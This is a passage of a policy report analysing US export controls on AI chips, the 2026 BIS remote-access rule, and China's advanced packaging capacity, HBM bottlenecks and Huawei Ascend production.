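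Warren's letter followed on July 17. She argued that BIS had "inadvertently stripped" the foundry rule of the licence requirement that made it work, and had recreated the conditions that let Huawei use Sophgo. She noted that BIS had published further guidance on June 17 in a file whose name began with "fdd-faqs", an apparent reference to the foundry due diligence rule. The document did not address the foundry question, and BIS later changed the file name. Warren asked for BIS's communications with foundries and OSATs, its licence records and the foundries' quarterly reports by August 7.

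Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told a House committee a few days earlier that a manufacturer supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would violate US controls. According to Warren, Kessler did not confirm that BIS was enforcing the worldwide requirement. His answer did not resolve the main problem, which is that a foundry may not know its customer is a front company. The presumption was meant to make the foundry seek a licence even when it has no evidence of a Chinese connection.

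Moolenaar, a Republican, also wanted BIS to state that the foundry rule remained in effect. In the letter, which the House Select Committee on China released on August 10, he wrote that many companies already seemed to read the regulations that way, but that others could use the ambiguity as cover. He suggested that BIS either issue guidance, or formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and create a separate worldwide licence requirement for foundries and OSATs.

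### The November 2026 changes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026. Most of the new rule concerns data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

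BIS replaced the worldwide licence requirement with the earlier one for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China and Russia. It also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it saw an "unacceptable risk" that buyers there would divert chips. Shipments to US-owned companies in those five countries don't need a licence if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements.

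BIS also narrowed the ways to overcome the foundry rule's presumption. The limits depend on where the designer is located and where its ultimate parent is headquartered, according to Morrison Foerster's law-firm summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The South Korean technology newspaper ETNews (2026) reports that designers can no longer use either packaging route if they or their ultimate parents are based in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or in one of the five added countries. Even for a small chip, a transistor count from TSMC or an approved OSAT no longer overcomes the presumption for these designers.

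They can still use the designer route, but few will qualify. None of the five added countries belongs to Country Group A:1 or A:5, so a company headquartered in Singapore, for example, cannot be an authorized designer. It can apply to BIS for approval by name, but until it is approved, its foundry will generally need a licence. A designer with a Chinese parent cannot become approved or authorized.

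According to ETNews, BIS wanted to prevent a scheme in which Chinese investors would set up a shell company in Southeast Asia, split a design so that each chip stayed below the transistor limit, and order the chips from a foundry in South Korea or Taiwan. The January 2025 rule already counted all the advanced logic dies in a package together. But a buyer could still use many small packages instead of a few large ones, with some loss of speed, or lie to the packager about the final product. BIS closed the packaging routes to these designers, and so stopped relying on the transistor count for the customers it trusted least.

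Under the new rule, a front company in Taiwan or Europe could still pass as an ordinary local designer if the foundry did not discover its Chinese parent. BIS now expects foundries to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

### How companies and China responded

TSMC ordered a halt to affected work at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtains a US licence, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. TSMC said only that it would comply with the new regulations as applicable. Before the change, TSMC could establish that some Chinese designs fell outside US controls by checking their computing power and other features. Another source said some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until November 19, but Reuters could not verify how those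 arrangements worked.

TSMC will generally make only 28- and 40-nanometre chips without HBM or advanced packaging for the affected Chinese designers. This goes further than the foundry rule's presumption, which does not apply to ordinary chips at those older nodes. TSMC may be guarding against another case in which a buyer uses a weak logic die to obtain something more valuable in the same package. It will also look more closely at each customer's parent company, main shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through an intermediary in Taiwan, the United States, Europe or Japan.

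Samsung has also suspended some chip shipments to Chinese customers, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters cites. Six of the 24 approved OSATs are South Korean: Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco. ETNews reports concern that they will lose business, because the packaging routes mainly served small and medium-sized designers that BIS had not approved. Designers in South Korea, Taiwan and other countries outside the restricted groups can still use those routes.

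China warned the United States of retaliation over the new restrictions, according to a headline in The Straits Times. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, but the changes already apply.

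## Would tighter packaging controls slow China's AI chip production?

An ordinary Chinese packager can still buy most foreign bonding machines and use them to assemble Chinese-made dies into AI processors. Analysts disagree about whether blocking those sales would reduce China's AI chip output much.

Supporters of tighter controls point out that few companies do the most advanced packaging. TSMC has most of the world's CoWoS capacity, and the leading toolmakers are in the United States and friendly countries. SemiAnalysis called for controls to cover Chinese packagers as well as memory makers in its September 2025 article *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Otherwise, a company that loses access to a tool can pay another Chinese company to do the same step.

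### The CSIS case against new controls

*The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024), a CSIS report by Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch, argues that new packaging controls would probably hurt American companies more than Chinese ones. Two American toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, funded the report. It says Chinese companies can escape US controls by replacing American suppliers with Chinese or third-country ones ("designing out") or by developing a technique that makes the controlled technology unnecessary ("designing around").

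They consider packaging a prime example of designing around export controls. They argue that a Chinese company that cannot make the densest dies can join several simpler ones, called chiplets, into a product that performs like a leading-edge chip. They doubt that controls could prevent this. Packaging tools work at the scale of micrometres, not nanometres, so they are easier to build, and companies in many countries, including China, already make them. China also has long experience in packaging, and in 2022 it accounted for 38% of the value added in chip packaging and testing worldwide.

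Whitney and colleagues cite two products as evidence that Chinese companies can do advanced packaging. YMTC, which makes storage memory, used hybrid bonding in a 232-layer chip that Apple planned to put in iPhones sold in China. The Jasminer X4, a cryptocurrency-mining chip, has memory bonded directly to logic. Both are real achievements, but neither joins large processor dies to HBM. The 38% figure includes ordinary packaging, and Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that few Chinese chiplet designs had become products. Their main example of designing out is silicon carbide wafers for electric cars, which have little to do with AI chips.

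Reinsch took the argument further in his CSIS column *Designing Out U.S. Technology*. He accepted that US controls had held China back in the short term. But he thought that within a few years the lost revenue could do more harm to US security than the controls prevented, because American companies fund research from their sales. He did not estimate the size of either harm.

### What Chinese packagers can make

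SJ Semiconductor, which the foundry SMIC and the packager JCET founded in 2014, gives the most detailed account of Chinese capabilities. The company claims to be level with the world's leaders in 2.5D packaging that uses silicon interposers. Its half-year report, SJ Semiconductor's *盛合晶微半导体有限公司2026年半年度报告* (2026), lists these processes:

| Process | Closest TSMC process | Stage in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
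| Silicon interposer, up to 3 times the reticle size | CoWoS-S | Mass production |
| Polymer interposer | CoWoS-R | Small trial runs |
| Silicon bridges | CoWoS-L | Full process verified |
| 3D stacking with microbumps | – | Mass production |
| 3D stacking with hybrid bonding | SoIC | Full process verified |

SJ Semiconductor has also developed a silicon-bridge process for packages six times the reticle size but has not yet put it into production. TSMC already mass-produces packages at five times the reticle size, so the claim of parity holds for the type of process but not for package size.

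The company's revenue more than doubled from 3.04 billion yuan in 2023 to 6.52 billion in 2025, according to Huajin Securities' broker note *盛合晶微（688820.SH） 新股覆盖研究* (2026). Multi-die packaging rose from 5.3% of revenue in 2022 to more than 56% by mid-2025, as The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China’s race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026) reports.

In the first half of 2026, however, SJ Semiconductor's multi-die revenue grew by only 2.6%, to about 1.83 billion yuan ($270 million). At $500 each, roughly the price of an advanced package elsewhere, that would be about 540,000 packages, though Chinese prices may be quite different. The company reported rising demand but a tight supply of core materials for this work. Substrates are one possible cause, since Ajinomoto has reportedly cut its supply to China of ABF film, which is used in substrates, by 30%. Companies in Taiwan, Japan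 and South Korea earned 88% of the world's advanced-substrate revenue, according to Whitney and colleagues.

Chinese packagers are investing heavily in new capacity:

- SJ Semiconductor began building a 9.8-billion-yuan project in Jiangyin in May 2026 and a 10-billion-yuan plant for 3D packaging in Shanghai in June.
- JCET plans a 7.8-billion-yuan plant in Shanghai and expects to finish the first phase in the second half of 2028, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s JCET to build new plant in Shanghai*. It has not disclosed the plant's planned capacity, as Yicai's *China's Biggest Chip Packaging Firm JCET Soars on USD1.2 Billion Expansion* (2026) notes.
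- Biwin, a memory company, plans to spend 4.5 billion yuan on memory packaging, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Biwin Jumps on USD670 Million Plan to Expand Memory Packaging Capacity*.

Li (2026) reports in *20 of China's OSATs push into advanced packaging amid EUV curbs* that smaller specialists and chiplet startups are also moving into the field.

These companies still depend on foreign tools, but can buy many of them legally. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, divides hybrid bonding and the steps around it into eight stages. It finds no export controls on the tools for five of them, and these tools include both kinds of hybrid bonder. It classes via filling as controlled, although the December 2024 rule has no entry specific to that step. Epoch also notes that Chinese buyers accounted for 45% of BESI's sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from roughly 27% in the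 first half of the year. Chinese alternatives are also appearing. The toolmaker Naura unveiled a hybrid bonder in March 2026.

### How Huawei packages its processors

Huawei's main AI processor in 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each and 128 gigabytes of HBM in eight 16-gigabyte stacks. A teardown that Epoch AI cites found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

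The Ascend 950, which followed in 2026, has two dies of only about 400 square millimetres each. Epoch thinks Huawei chose smaller dies because it now relies more on SMIC, whose process produces more defects. To illustrate the effect of size, Epoch assumes a defect rate at which 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work. At that rate, about 18% of 665-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 35% of 400-square-millimetre ones.

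Packaging therefore helps Huawei get more usable silicon from a poor manufacturing process, much as CSIS researchers expected. But it has not produced leading-edge performance. The two dies in the 950 have about the same total area as the single die in Nvidia's H100 from 2022, yet the 950 performs only about half as many 8-bit operations a second.

Huawei makes the 950 in two versions. The 950DT has HBM and a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second. The 950PR's bandwidth is only 1.6 terabytes a second, and Epoch believes its memory is similar to LPDDR, the low-power type found in phones. Huawei designed the 950PR for "prefill", the stage in which a language model processes the user's prompt. Prefill needs less bandwidth than writing the answer.

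Chinese packagers appear able to do all of this. If a 910C's dies and memory shared one interposer, they would cover about 2,200 square millimetres plus gaps, or at least 2.6 times the reticle size. SJ Semiconductor mass-produces interposers up to three times the reticle size. A 950DT would need a little over half as much area as a 910C, not counting any separate dies for input and output.

Huawei's packaging needs will be harder to meet over the next few years. Huawei plans to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, while Epoch expects SMIC's transistor density to improve by only 20%. If the rest of the performance gain came entirely from more silicon, the logic dies would cover more than three times the reticle size, before adding any HBM. Huawei would then need a process like SJ Semiconductor's six-reticle one, at good yields and in volume. Design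 improvements could reduce the area needed.

### Which input limits production most?

According to SemiAnalysis, a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limited China's AI chip production in 2025. It estimated that SMIC could supply enough dies for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million older 910Bs, but that Huawei would have only enough HBM to ship about 805,000 processors. Consistent with this estimate, Chinese officials in trade talks asked Washington to relax the HBM controls, but did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC.

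SemiAnalysis also predicted that, without smuggling, Huawei's output would fall in 2026. It expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch instead estimates that output will nearly double to 1.5 million processors, which matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's own expectations:

| Processor | Source of memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
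| 950PR | LPDDR-type memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Half of these processors do not use HBM. Huawei got around the HBM shortage by using a different kind of memory, but the resulting chip suits fewer tasks. Epoch AI estimates that all 1.5 million processors combined will have less than 4% of the computing power that Nvidia ships in 2026. It calls its smuggling figures highly speculative, but doubling them would not change this comparison much.

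The 750,000 Ascends with HBM would require roughly 3,000 interposer wafers a month, about 2% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. This assumes one interposer per processor and an 80% packaging yield, the rate Epoch uses in part of its model.

Some observers see packaging as what limits China's AI chip production. *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Wilcox, 2026) cites a March 2026 Chinese securities report that makes this claim. In June, *JCET's US$1.1bn expansion shows where China's AI chip crunch is moving* (Li, 2026) placed the bottleneck increasingly in packaging and testing. These views conflict with Epoch's less than they seem to, because making HBM is largely a packaging task. A manufacturer has to etch vias through the memory dies and thin, stack and bond them. CXMT makes the memory wafers, and according to SemiAnalysis, JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to add the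 vias and stack the dies.

Packaging controls would probably reduce AI chip output mainly by slowing HBM production, and the effect would take time. Epoch uses SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT's HBM capacity will reach 55,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027 and 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. It assumes five months between starting a wafer and finishing a processor. If a tool shortage froze capacity at the end-2027 level, CXMT's HBM supply for processors finished in 2028 would be only about 13% lower than if capacity had kept growing steadily. Supply for processors finished in 2029 would be more than 40% lower, even if CXMT would otherwise have stopped expanding at 100,000 wafers a month.

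Memory may matter less by 2028. Epoch expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers in 2026, but 11 times as much in 2028. The weaker performance of Huawei's dies would then account for more of the gap between the two companies.

### Tongfu's licence from AMD

Chinese companies already have some American packaging technology. In 2016 AMD sold Tongfu an 85% stake in its packaging plants in Suzhou, China, and Penang, Malaysia, for about $371 million. A Chinese state investment fund supplied roughly three-quarters of the money. The US committee that screens foreign investments did not review the sale, because packaging then looked like routine, low-value work.

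AMD also licensed its packaging technology to the two plants. Wilcox found the terms in Tongfu's filing with China's securities regulator. The licence is free, permanent and irrevocable, and stays in effect even if AMD sells its remaining 15%. Tongfu cannot transfer the licence or use the technology outside those two plants, but it can serve any customer from them.

Export controls require a licence before a transfer, but AMD transferred this technology to Tongfu more than eight years before the first China-wide packaging controls and has no contractual right to take it back. BIS could put Tongfu on the Entity List to restrict its access to new tools and parts, but Tongfu's engineers would keep what they had learned.

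The licence's value to China's AI industry is uncertain. It covers the processes AMD was using at the time, which Wilcox considers a foundation for newer methods, but AMD relies on TSMC to package its MI300X accelerator. In a passage about the former AMD plants, Tongfu's filing lists Huawei's chip-design subsidiary, HiSilicon, as an important customer. Wilcox found no public record of Tongfu using the licensed technology for anyone but AMD, and Tongfu has declined to say whether the Penang plant packages Ascend processors.

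AMD also still depends on these plants. In the first nine months of 2025, it bought $1.5 billion of services from them, 25% more than a year earlier. Wilcox believes no other supplier could take over that volume.

### Proposals for going further

SemiAnalysis wants BIS to put CXMT on the Entity List and to extend controls to the packagers that work with it. Listing CXMT alone would leave JCET and Tongfu free to buy tools for stacking its memory. Listing the packagers too would cover more of the process, but it would affect ordinary phone and computer chips, and a Tongfu listing could disrupt AMD's supply. BIS could limit these effects by restricting only tools for HBM and AI processors, though it would have to trust packagers not to switch tools between products. CXMT also stockpiled years' worth of equipment in 2024 because it expected to be listed, so even a strict rule might take a while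 to have much effect.

Controls on bonders would close the most obvious gap in the tool list, but might do little to slow HBM production. SemiAnalysis concedes that manufacturers can run older bonders more slowly without adding much cost. Hybrid bonders matter more for Huawei's plan to stack logic dies, but Epoch does not expect Ascend processors to use such stacking until 2030. YMTC also uses hybrid bonding for ordinary storage chips, so a China-wide ban on hybrid bonders would affect much more than AI.

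A US rule would also need European support. If BIS added bonders to its China-wide equipment rule, companies shipping from Singapore would generally need a licence. BESI and EV Group could keep shipping from the Netherlands and Austria, because the rule exempts both countries.

Aligning US and Japanese export controls more closely would probably do more to slow China's HBM production. American companies need a licence to sell China advanced tools for etching vias, but Japanese suppliers can still sell CXMT leading-edge equipment for making them, according to SemiAnalysis. It says Japan and the Netherlands often match US controls six months late or not at all, which gives Chinese buyers time to stockpile. SemiAnalysis wants allies to coordinate their timing and control re-exports through other countries. It also wants South Korea to enforce the memory controls more closely, because Samsung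 supplied most of China's HBM stockpile.

Allies also differ on servicing. Whitney and colleagues note that foreign toolmakers can still maintain equipment on site in China, while American companies cannot. A shared limit on servicing could reduce the output of machines China already has. But many toolmakers earn more than 40% of their revenue in China, so their governments have a strong reason to refuse. The CSIS paper favours more joint controls, but suggests that allies may agree only to narrow ones that leave out areas such as memory chips. Memory chips are the input that currently limits Huawei most.

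SemiAnalysis also supports controls that the Trump administration proposed in its 2025 AI Action Plan on subsystems, the major components inside chipmaking tools. These would make it harder for companies such as Naura to replace foreign machines. Again, the United States could not impose these controls effectively alone, since Switzerland's VAT Group, for example, supplies critical vacuum parts.

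In June 2026, Taiwan was considering much tougher limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China, according to *Taiwan reportedly weighs tougher AI chip export curbs* (Chen, 2026). Such limits would help against smuggling of finished chips but would not stop Chinese packagers from using their own lines.

Wilcox raises two other possibilities. US investment screeners could claim the power to review technology licences that predate a 2018 reform, or BIS could refuse to approve packagers that hold irrevocable licences from American companies. The second would not affect Tongfu, which cannot join the approved list because it is Chinese.

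Opponents warn that all these measures would speed up Chinese substitution. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, a second CSIS report, Reinsch (2024) argued that existing tool controls had already pushed Chinese buyers towards domestic and third-country suppliers. Supporters can reply that China was pursuing self-sufficiency anyway. Its leaders circulated a plan to replace Western technology weeks before the October 2022 controls, and Naura developed a hybrid bonder while Chinese companies could still buy BESI's. But fear of future controls may have encouraged Naura's customers, so the Naura example is inconclusive.

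Retaliation is a more immediate risk. China has already responded to US chip restrictions by cutting exports of rare earths and magnets. According to SemiAnalysis, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Washington had to let Nvidia resume some sales to China to get those shipments moving again.

Whitney and colleagues would rather spend money on American packaging, including $1.6 billion in federal research funding. They also discuss returning to the older US policy of letting China buy technology a generation or two behind the best. But they doubt this would undo the damage, because Chinese companies no longer consider American suppliers reliable.
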